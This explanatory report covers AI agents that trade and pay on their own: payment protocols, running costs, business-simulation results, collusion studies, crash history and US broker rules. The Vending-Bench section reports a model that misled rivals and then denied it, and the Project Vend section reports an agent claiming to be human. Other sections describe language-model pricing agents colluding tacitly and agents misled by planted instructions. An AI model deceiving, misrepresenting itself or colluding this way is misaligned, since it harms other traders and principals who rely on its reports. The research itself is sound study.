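| A web cache stores paid content | Other people could get the content for free | Seller |
| A seller writes its listing to attract agents | One such listing won 71.8% of the agents' choices | Buyer |

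Some servers deliver without recording which payment authorizations they have already seen, so the same authorization can be used for more than one delivery even though the blockchain takes the payment only once. Li and colleagues recommend recording each authorization before delivery. They reported several of the problems to Coinbase.

The misleading listing is probably the most serious of these problems for a market agent. The agent may pay only a cent for false data but lose hundreds of dollars trading on it.

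### Purchases tied to a signed instruction

The Agentic Payment Protocol (AP2) is designed for shopping, and lets companies check an agent's purchases against limits its user has signed. It calls the signed documents mandates, though each covers a single task and not everything the agent may do. Suppose a principal wants an agent to find a data subscription for at most $50. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent can complete the purchase while the principal is away:

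1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one limiting what it may buy and the other how it may pay. Both include the agent's public key, which others use to check its signature.
2. The principal reviews and approves the mandates in an interface that has to run on ordinary code, not a language model.
3. The agent chooses a subscription, and the merchant signs the details of the order.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that exact order. They are tied to it by a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order.
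5. The company that holds the principal's payment details checks the payment against the signed limits. If it complies, the company issues a credential for the purchase.
6. The merchant checks the order against the limits, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order. The agent receives signed receipts.

When the principal is present, they can approve the final order. Whether or not they are present, ordinary code has to do the checking, so an agent that has read a planted instruction can't spend $500 under a $50 limit. It can still buy a useless subscription for $49 if the limits allow it.

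A thief who copies an open mandate also needs the agent's private key to use it. With both, the thief could make a purchase within the limits until the mandate expires. The specification therefore recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

AP2 forbids an agent from using an open mandate for another order unless the previous order was rejected. The agent itself must follow this rule, even though the specification treats it as a possible attacker, so a careful payment company would keep its own record of which mandates an agent has used. If a purchase is disputed, the signed mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party agreed to, but the specification does not set out how to resolve the dispute.

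These standards are still new. x402 processed more than 100 million payments in its first months, according to x402's own figures. Mao and colleagues described AP2 in early 2026 as a research proposal without a widely used implementation. Their review lists 12 ways a failure in one part of a payment system can cause harm in another, but they found little direct evidence for some of these.

The payment an agent signs may differ from the one it decided to make. The x402 example writes 1 cent as "10000" because it counts USDC in millionths. A model that decides to pay $1 but writes "100000000" instead of "1000000" would offer $100. Ordinary code should convert the units and check the result before the agent signs.

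### What it costs to keep an agent running

The agents in Prediction Arena ran every 15 to 45 minutes, which is 32 to 96 times a day. If each run costs an assumed 50 cents for the model and its searches, the daily bill is $16 to $48. The yearly cost, as a share of the account, is

cost share = runs per day × cost per run × 365 / account size

| Setup | Cost per year | Share of the account |
|---|---|---|
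| $10,000 account, 50 cents per run | $5,840 to $17,520 | 58% to 175% |
| Same account, cheaper model at 5 cents per run | $584 to $1,752 | 6% to 18% |
| Same account, 4 runs a day at 50 cents | $730 | 7% |
| $100,000 account, 50 cents per run | $5,840 to $17,520 | 6% to 18% |

The agent has to earn $16 to $48 a day to pay for its model before its owner makes any profit. In the earlier trade, the expected profit was 5 cents on each 61-cent contract, so the agent would have to buy 320 to 960 such contracts a day to cover that cost.

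A cheaper model may forecast less accurately, and an agent that runs only four times a day may miss important news. As a compromise, ordinary code can monitor prices and news feeds continuously and call the expensive model only when something changes.

A larger account spreads the cost over more money, but it can't always invest that money at good prices. Suppose 500 of these contracts are on offer at 60 cents, another 500 at 61 cents, and so on. If the fee stays at 1 cent, buying the first 500 costs $305 and has an expected profit of $25. Buying all the contracts up to 64 cents costs $1,575 and has an expected profit of $75, so about five times the money earns only three times the profit. The owner of a large account therefore has to find more markets, and researching them adds to the running costs.

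In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a year-long business simulation, models wrote an average of 60 to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost $600 to $1,000, and the owner would also have to pay for the text the model reads.

### Months without supervision

Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses, provides some of the best evidence on how agents perform when they run unattended for long periods. In its first Vending-Bench, models managed a simulated vending machine. dvmblog's *evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) describes models that misread delivery schedules, treated missing stock as if it had arrived, or got stuck in loops. One tried to contact the FBI because the simulation kept charging it a daily fee.

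Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as possible. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine and deal with refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier that had already closed. The model also bought soda at $2.40 a can.

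Results have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, finished with an average of about $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. In this simulation, the best models now work steadily throughout the year, without the gradual breakdowns seen in early tests. But GPT-6 Astra still made only about a quarter of the $63,000 that a good human strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

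Some of the more capable models also earned money dishonestly. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs found no such deception by Claude Opus 4.8, but that model earned less (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier behavior (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). In this game, the models were scored only on their final balance, and a principal might judge a trading agent the same way.

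Real customers have exposed other weaknesses. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* recounts the project's first two phases. In the first, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes below cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

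In the second phase, newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking customers and stock. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which cut discounts by 80% and halved the number of free items. But Seymour Cash also tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", which adds to running costs when the owner pays per token.

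Checklists were more useful. Claudius had to look up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price, and this led to higher prices and more realistic promises. A trading program can require an agent to check a contract's rules and the account's current positions before proposing an order.

Claude fared much worse in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in December 2025, even with another AI agent as its chief executive. It started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A market agent also deals with people who profit from its mistakes, and they can keep trying to exploit it for as long as it runs.

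In 2026 Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) put the rent at $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year. By September the shop was losing money quickly. Like the shop, an agent that runs an expensive model on a small trading account must cover high fixed costs before it makes any profit.

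The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gave three models real money to start online businesses of their own choice. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each model ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each one and no human help. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
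| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The businesses ran for only 77 hours, too short a time to show whether any could have recovered its startup costs. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. In Prediction Arena, the one agent that never traded had the best Polymarket result. An agent can therefore rank well on short-term profit by doing nothing, so a principal should also look at what the agent did.

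### Right about the event, wrong about the ruling

An agent can forecast an event correctly and still lose its stake if the official ruling goes the other way. In 2025, traders exchanged more than $200 million through a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. The rules required a consensus of credible reporting. After a series of disputes, a vote by holders of the UMA token settled the contract as No, so an agent that had bought Yes after correctly predicting the outfit would have lost everything it paid.

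Such a loss is unlikely on any one contract but likely over many months. If one settlement in 200 contradicted what most observers think happened, an agent that held 300 unrelated contracts to settlement would have a 78% chance of encountering at least one such settlement (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰).

The agent can include this risk in its forecast. If p is the chance that the event happens and w is the chance that the ruling contradicts it, a Yes contract is worth

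p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × w

With p = 99% and w = 5%, the contract is worth about 94 cents. Buying it at 96 cents would lose money on average, even though the event is almost certain.

This matters most to agents that buy contracts almost certain to pay out, just before they settle. 0xjacobzhao describes an agent from UnifAI, another cryptocurrency project, that buys Polymarket contracts priced above 95 cents and has won close to 95% of the time. At an average price of 96 cents, one losing contract would cancel the profit from 24 winning ones, so the agent would have to win 96% of the time to break even, before fees.

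A contested settlement also ties up the agent's money for four to six days. Polystrat prefers contracts that settle within four days, which normally frees its money quickly, but a dispute can more than double the wait. The agent's software should therefore count a position as money at risk until the payout arrives, even if the event has already happened.

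## Can agents that keep to their limits still distort a market?

Agents that keep to their limits can still distort a market, because a limit on one account does not control what thousands of accounts do together. Trading programs can learn to trade less aggressively against each other, which makes prices less accurate. Agents built on similar models can all sell at once. In a little-traded contract, one modest order can shift a price that other agents then treat as information. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and small experiments, because large numbers of AI agents have not yet traded together for long.

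Suppose 1,000 agents each send one $500 order, and each agent is as likely to buy as to sell. The typical gap between total buying and total selling (its standard deviation) is

net order = s × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

where s is the size of each order, N the number of agents and ρ the correlation between any two agents' decisions. If the agents decide independently, most of the orders cancel out and the net order is about $16,000. With a correlation of only 0.2, it is about $224,000, or 14 times as much, although every agent is still within its $500 limit.

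Shared errors can also make prices less accurate. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market can produce accurate prices even from naive traders, but only if their mistakes are independent. Agents that learned from similar data or run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

### Collusion without an agreement

Competitors collude tacitly when they hold back from competing without ever agreeing to do so. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could learn this. In each period of their simulated market, participants trade a new asset that pays its true value at the end of the period, much like an option on its last day. There are four kinds of participant:

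- Informed traders know the true value. The main version has two of them, and others have up to nine.
- Noise traders buy or sell at random.
- Price-based investors ignore news and buy more when the price is below its long-run average.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders and sets the price.

An informed trader who knows that the asset is worth more than usual wants to buy it, but buying raises the price. Suppose the true value is $1 above average, and let X be the share of that gap that the informed traders' combined orders close. They earn 1 − X on each unit. When there are many price-based investors, the number of units they buy is proportional to X, so their combined profit is proportional to

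X(1 − X)

Combined profit is highest when X is one half. Two competing traders buy more, raising X to 2/3, because each ignores the extra cost its purchases impose on the other. The price rises by 67 cents instead of 50, which makes it more accurate, but the traders' combined profit is 11% below the maximum.

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's current true value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

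new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

Each program mostly chooses orders at random at first, and later mostly chooses the order with the highest estimate. The programs cannot communicate, and each one's reward is its own profit. They still earned more than competing traders would, by a method that depended on the amount of random trading.

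With little random trading, the programs learned to punish each other for trading aggressively. If both trade cautiously, the price responds only moderately to the asset's value, so a strong response indicates that one of them traded more. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to place a larger order for one period, it earned more at its rival's expense. In the next period both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and then they went back to trading cautiously. Over time they captured about 75% of the extra profit available to a cartel, which put their profits about 10% above the competitive level. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers hid the previous price from the programs.

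When there was a lot of random trading, the programs did not respond to a rival's larger order. They placed small orders because of a flaw in how they learned. A large order loses a lot of money when random trades happen to push the price the same way. After such an unlucky loss, the program gives that order size a very low profit estimate and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. Lucky gains do less harm, because the program keeps using that order size until the estimate comes down. The programs therefore all end up avoiding large orders, and each profits from the others doing the same.

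In both cases, more collusion made prices less informative and the market less able to absorb orders. When there was little random trading, each program earned about 54 units per period and the price-based investors lost about 108. A cap on order size would not have protected those investors, because the programs collude by trading less than they would if they competed. Limiting the programs' memory would prevent the punishments, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the learning flaw.

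In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers report no agreement, communication or intent. His objection matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but the price-based investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

### Do the results apply to real markets?

Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one trade a second, that would take from eight months to almost 1,600 years. The researchers point out that firms often train such programs in simulated markets first. But programs trained separately by different firms would not have learned to respond to each other.

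Evidence from outside finance suggests that algorithms can learn to collude faster in practice. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose gradually over a couple of years as pricing software spread. That is about as long as people have taken to start colluding.

Language models may not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models set prices for competing companies. Each model saw both companies' past prices and its own sales. The prompt instructed it in ordinary language to maximize long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating with its rival or punishing it. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. An updated version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

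Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on prices. A prompt that repeated the importance of long-run profit led to higher prices than one that mentioned selling more by charging less. Fish and colleagues also rewound some runs and replaced the model's reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. Prices rose, which is evidence that concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices.

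Pricing a product differs from trading on news, but an agent that posts offers to buy and sell on an exchange also sets prices. If only two such agents were active in an event contract, they might learn to keep the spread wide.

Simulated markets also tend to have few competitors. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much this matters, using pricing agents built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1:

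| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |
| Two agents, one of them told to focus on short-term profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |

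Three agents charged higher prices than two did, but collusion largely disappeared with five. Dou and colleagues also found less collusion as they added traders, although when there was little random trading, the decline began only at four traders. Collusion is therefore most plausible in small markets where two or three agents post nearly all the offers. Many more traders compete in a heavily traded share, and they are likely to differ in their goals, data and methods.

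### When many agents sell at once

Automated trading produced a famous crash on May 6, 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, describes what happened. Share prices had been falling all day when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

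High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes. Then an exchange safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, some individual shares traded for as little as a cent.

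The selling program stayed within its 9% target, and the high-speed firms kept their positions small. The crash came from how these programs responded to each other. How much the mutual fund's program contributed is disputed, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing deceptive orders that day.

None of these programs was a language model. Agents built on language models could pose a different problem, because even those with separate owners may reach the same conclusion from the same news. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents without controls nearly doubled the depth of a crash that began elsewhere.

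AI models' investment advice already shows signs of crowding. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all recommended holding only a few assets. One version of ChatGPT chose about 20, mostly large technology companies, and put 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia. If many customers followed this advice, the same bad news would give them all a reason to sell.

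Giving agents different personalities seems to help very little. Quantpedia's *Do LLM "Crowds" Produce Investment Signals?* describes a test in which a language model picked shares while playing many different investors. The portfolio they agreed on shared 92% of its holdings with the one the model chose without a role, and 100 roles gave essentially the same result as 25.

Better models may make the problem worse. *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, a post on the blog klementoninvesting, summarizes research by economist Andrew Lo and colleagues, who gave seven language models 64 variations of the facts about a share. The more capable models' valuations changed less from one variation to the next. The post also argues that models from different developers tend to agree because they use the same information. Some agreement is desirable, since good analysts should reach similar conclusions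 from the same facts, but agreement also makes simultaneous buying or selling more likely.

Other evidence suggests that language models are less prone to panic than simpler programs. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors who each decided whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Q-learning programs all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an action after a bad experience and so never finds out that it is usually safe. Dou and colleagues' programs avoided large orders for much the same reason.

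Investors based on language models never withdrew when the fund's investments were strong. When the investments were middling, the models chose differently from one another, which made total withdrawals harder to predict. In laboratory trading games, language models have also tended to follow the crowd less than people do, although instructions to maximize profit can make them follow it more.

### The Bank of England's warning

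In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could make prices swing more violently in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Breeden considered this especially dangerous if the agents' goals drift from what their owners or the public want. A central bank therefore has to ask both whether each firm uses its models properly and whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behavior.

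The warning was mainly about the future. Citing a report by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. AI's autonomy in investment decisions also appears limited in the euro area. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI full or partial autonomy over investment recommendations or trades.

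These figures cover professional firms, not individual customers such as those using Robinhood's ready-made agents, which all run on models from just two developers.

The Bank of England is also helping to study what makes agents act alike. It is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The project will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will examine how the models interpret information, divide their money and respond to limits over time. BIS's *Project Logos* poster adds that they will test the agents under stress and look for ways to change their behavior.

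BIS announced the project in June 2026 and lists it as ongoing. It has not published any results, so the project has not yet shown what makes the agents more or less alike.

### Moving the price of a thin market

A single agent can distort a price when few others are trading. Suppose the contract on the bill from the earlier example trades little, with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40. Sellers are offering 200 Yes contracts at each of 40, 45, 50 and 55 cents, and the next offer is at 60. A buyer takes all 800 contracts for $380 plus about $8 in fees, then posts a bid for 100 more at 56. The displayed price jumps from 37 to 58 cents even though there has been no news.

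If the bill's true chance is still 37%, the 800 contracts are worth $296 on average, so moving the price costs the buyer about $92. In a busy market with 50,000 contracts on offer at every cent from 40 to 59, the buyer would have to buy a million of them, at an expected loss of about $125,000 before fees. Losing $92 could be worthwhile for someone who wants a headline about the bill's rising chances, or who holds a larger position elsewhere that depends on this price.

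The sample mandate's hard limits would allow the purchase. The software would ask a person to approve it, but the request might not show how far the order would move the price. A principal can add a check that rejects any order that would buy at more than, say, 3 cents above the current best offer. An agent that has misread the contract's rules could place the same order without intending to mislead anyone.

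Other agents may then repeat the error. Suppose an agent independently puts the bill's chance at 37%, then averages its forecast with the price, using the weights that Alur and colleagues found for busy markets. It now forecasts

(2/3 × 58%) + (1/3 × 37%) = 51%

Readers may take this forecast as independent confirmation of the higher price, although most of the change in the forecast came from the price itself.

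The agent will also do less to correct the price. It can buy No at 44 cents, or 45 with the fee. If it relied on its own forecast of 37%, the Kelly formula would have it stake about 33% of its account. With a forecast of 51%, it stakes only 7%. An agent that copies the market price would not bet against it. Giving the market price as much weight as works well in busy markets is therefore dangerous in thin ones. A builder can give the price less weight when few contracts are on offer, or use the average price over several days.

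### How long do such distortions last?

In busy or closely watched markets, traders have often corrected distorted prices quickly. For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Rhode and Strumpf made random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, during the 2000 US presidential election. They also examined earlier attempts to manipulate election markets. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their previous levels.

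A larger experiment found more lasting effects. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effects faded but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to distort. Traders have less reason to correct a price when no real money is at stake, so distortions may last longer on Manifold than in a similar market on Kalshi or Polymarket.

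Even when traders bet real money, a distorted price may not correct quickly if someone keeps buying. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi studied Intrade, a now-closed prediction market, during the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign. One trader accounted for about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost about $4 million. The trader may have wanted to make Romney look stronger or may have expected him to win, and other traders could not tell which from the price.

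### How automated traders can make prices more accurate

The market that Dou and colleagues simulated also illustrates an argument for automated trading. When there are many price-based investors, n competing informed traders close n/(n + 1) of the gap between the average price and the true value. Two traders close 67% of it, nine close 90%, and a perfect cartel closes half. With no informed traders, the price would contain no new information about the asset. Colluding agents therefore make prices less accurate than competing agents would, but more accurate than they would be without informed traders.

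Agents can also correct errors that are too small to interest a person. In the example of the bill, the buyer left an offer to buy 100 more Yes contracts at 56 cents. An agent that knew the true chance was 37% could take the other side for an expected profit of about $18. Researching the bill might take a person hours, while an agent's run might cost 50 cents. If enough agents search thin markets for such errors, distortions should end sooner and manipulation should become more expensive.

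This argument depends on each agent having its own information. Nine agents that use the same model and read the same article may provide little more information than one. If they all rely on the market price, they may not correct it at all. The correlation between agents' orders, which an exchange could measure from its own records, is therefore more informative than the number of agents.

### Remedies for the whole market

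The remedy depends on what is causing the distortion. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of agent on hourly cryptocurrency prices. Agents that followed the crowd caused the most frequent periods of market stress, but these were short, while agents trained to manipulate prices caused the fewest and longest periods. Zheng therefore favors rules for particular kinds of behavior over uniform limits on price swings or trading volume. This was a pilot with three cryptocurrencies, so it is weak evidence about other markets.

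**Market-wide halts.** Breeden raises the possibility of limiting or stopping trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. The five-second pause in 2010 is evidence that even a very short halt can interrupt a cycle of automated selling. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a halt also prevented the agents from deepening the crash. But a halt stops people from trading on real news, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. If the halt covers only one exchange, the selling can move to another.

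Halts are harder to use in prediction markets, where a price can rightly jump from 40 cents to nearly a dollar as soon as a result is known. Halts also don't prevent collusion, which keeps prices slightly wrong for long periods without any sudden fall.

Keppo and colleagues' results support having agents with different goals, data and learning methods. But combining a larger model with a smaller one barely reduced collusion, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. A regulator therefore cannot assume a market is safe just because its traders use models of different sizes or each agent has its own investing style. Principals also have little reason to choose a less accurate model just to make the market more varied.

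Breeden suggests exploring whether agents' goals could include public-policy aims such as financial stability. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes designing markets in which agents coordinate around shared public goals. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded when told to avoid collusion, so instructions can have some effect. However, the effect of wording in Fish and colleagues' experiment suggests that a regulator could not judge an agent's behavior just by reading its prompt.

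An agent instructed to avoid selling during a crash, to help keep the market stable, may also lose its owner money for everyone else's benefit. If other agents sell anyway, its owner takes a larger loss and the price falls almost as far. Few owners would choose that instruction unless the rules required every large trader to follow it.

A small fee on each trade would make it expensive to pass the same contracts back and forth within seconds, as high-speed firms did in 2010. But some of those firms also post the offers that other people trade against, and the fee might lead them to widen their spreads or leave the market.

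Fees also discourage traders from correcting prices. In the original example of the bill, an extra charge of 1 cent per contract would widen the range of forecasts at which no trade is profitable from 33–41% to 32–42%, so larger errors would go uncorrected. Fees could also make collusion easier by driving out competitors. Fees therefore suit markets where traders resell within seconds better than thin prediction markets, which need more people and agents willing to trade.

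## Who is answerable for an agent's trades, and what do the rules require?

When an agent makes a bad trade with a customer's money, the customer usually bears the loss. US brokers' terms treat the agent's decisions as the customer's own, and US law does not make the AI company or the agent's builder automatically liable. The broker must still check orders before they reach an exchange, but those checks mainly protect the broker and the market. The main rules for automated trading were written before language models began trading, and Breeden has argued that present frameworks were not designed with autonomous agents in mind.

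### One bad trade

Suppose a customer deposits $5,000 in a separate brokerage account and connects an agent that a small company built on a large AI company's model. The customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a share that trades at $40. The agent confuses dollars with shares and buys 100 shares for $4,000. By the time the customer notices, the price has fallen to $30. The customer has lost $1,000 but would have lost only $25 on the purchase they asked for, so the mistake cost $975.

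| Party | What its contract usually provides | What the law still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The agent's trades count as the customer's own | Pay for the shares; obey the laws on manipulation and insider trading |
| Agent builder | The software comes "as is", or the builder caps what it will pay | Not mislead customers; possibly register with a regulator |
| AI company | It excludes or caps liability for what the model produces | Not mislead customers; other duties are unsettled |
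| Broker | It takes no responsibility for the agent's decisions | Check orders, execute them properly, keep records and supervise its own business |
| Exchange | It limits its liability for trades | Run an orderly market and enforce its rules |

Robinhood, for example, states in its terms that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents customers connect, and that customers assume all risk for their orders, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). These terms apply even when the agent trades without asking first, as The Decoder reports in *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

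The exchange is unlikely to undo the trade. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices, but the agent paid the normal price for the wrong number of shares. The seller did nothing wrong and keeps the $4,000.

The customer could sue the builder but would have to show that the agent misread a clear instruction. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, which would help establish the facts. But the builder's terms may exclude the claim, and courts in many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A claim against the AI company is even harder, because the company supplied a general-purpose model and the builder decided how to use it.

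European law offers little more help with this kind of loss. New EU product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not trading losses.

In LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), lawyers at Husch Blackwell expect developers, platforms and users to dispute responsibility for years unless Congress sets clearer rules. They compare the issue to whether programmers who write cryptocurrency software are liable for what people do with it, another question courts have not settled.

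### Duties a broker cannot sign away

A broker can use a contract to set who bears an ordinary trading loss, but not to escape its legal duties. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it, or the rules of self-regulatory bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers.

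According to LexBlog, Robinhood's "assume all risk" clause suggests that the user is responsible even for the agent's legal violations. But a private contract does not bind the SEC or prosecutors, who can still pursue the broker for its own failures.

In the example, the broker would owe the customer compensation if it had executed the order twice or ignored a spending cap it had promised to enforce. The customer has a much weaker claim if the broker correctly executed the order it received.

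Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a trade or strategy to a retail customer must also act in that customer's best interest. If a customer connects an outside agent to choose trades, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. That argument is weaker for the ready-made agents that Robinhood began offering in September 2026, because Robinhood supplies them.

### The US market access rule

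SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), such a broker must have controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
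- block trades in securities that the customer may not trade;
- let only authorized people and accounts use its trading systems;
- send reports of completed trades immediately to surveillance staff.

The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the rule covers both orders typed by a person and orders generated by a computer. An AI agent's orders for shares or share options are therefore not exempt. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over the required checks, so checks in the agent's own software cannot replace them. The broker may use another company's tools if that company is independent of the customer. It may also assign some regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the final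 customer better, but not to a retail customer or their agent.

The mistaken $4,000 order would probably pass, because the account held enough cash and 100 shares is an ordinary order size. The rule is meant to limit the broker's financial exposure, and a customer who makes a bad trade with their own cash doesn't create any.

Now suppose the agent never receives a confirmation and sends the order 60 times. If the broker let every order through, the account would own 6,000 shares, and a fall from $40 to $30 would cost $60,000. The customer has only $5,000, so the broker could lose up to $55,000. The credit limit should stop this at the second order, since the first leaves only $1,000 in the account. The check for duplicates might also catch it.

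The SEC's staff expect brokers to base each customer's limit on the customer's finances and trading patterns, and to adjust it when those change. If a customer who used to trade twice a month starts using an agent that trades fifty times a day, the broker has good reason to review the limit.

Some brokers apply the rule poorly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that firms had set unreasonable limits, left some order types out of their price checks, or relied on vendors' tools without understanding them. It recommends testing whether a large order in a thinly traded security would get past the controls, and suggests adding a check on how far an order would move the price.

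The rule has two important gaps for market agents. It covers only securities, so it does not apply to event contracts that trade as derivatives under CFTC supervision, or to most cryptocurrencies. It also covers only the broker with access to the exchange. If a customer's broker sends orders through a larger firm, the larger firm has to run the checks.

### What happened at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which traded shares for customers and for itself, was the first firm the SEC penalized under the rule. The SEC (2013) traced the firm's loss of control to two programming mistakes. In 2005, Knight moved a piece of code in the system that sent its orders to exchanges. The move broke an old function that Knight no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and certain customer orders began to trigger the broken function.

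Knight's system could no longer recognize when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. On August 1, 2012, it received 212 customer orders and sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight traded over 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, but the SEC considered them a missed opportunity to find the fault.

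Knight lacked two checks that would have made a large difference. It did not compare the orders leaving the system with the orders that had entered it, which would have exposed the millions of orders it was sending to fill just 212. It also had not linked the account that received the shares to its automated limits on the firm's total exposure. The SEC criticized Knight's annual review for mostly listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, while paying too little attention to what would happen if the order system failed.

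Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The loss therefore gave other firms a far stronger reason than the penalty to improve their controls. Knight bore the loss because it owned the unwanted shares. If a retail customer's agent had the same fault, the customer would bear the loss first, and the broker would bear it only after the customer's money ran out.

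### The European rules

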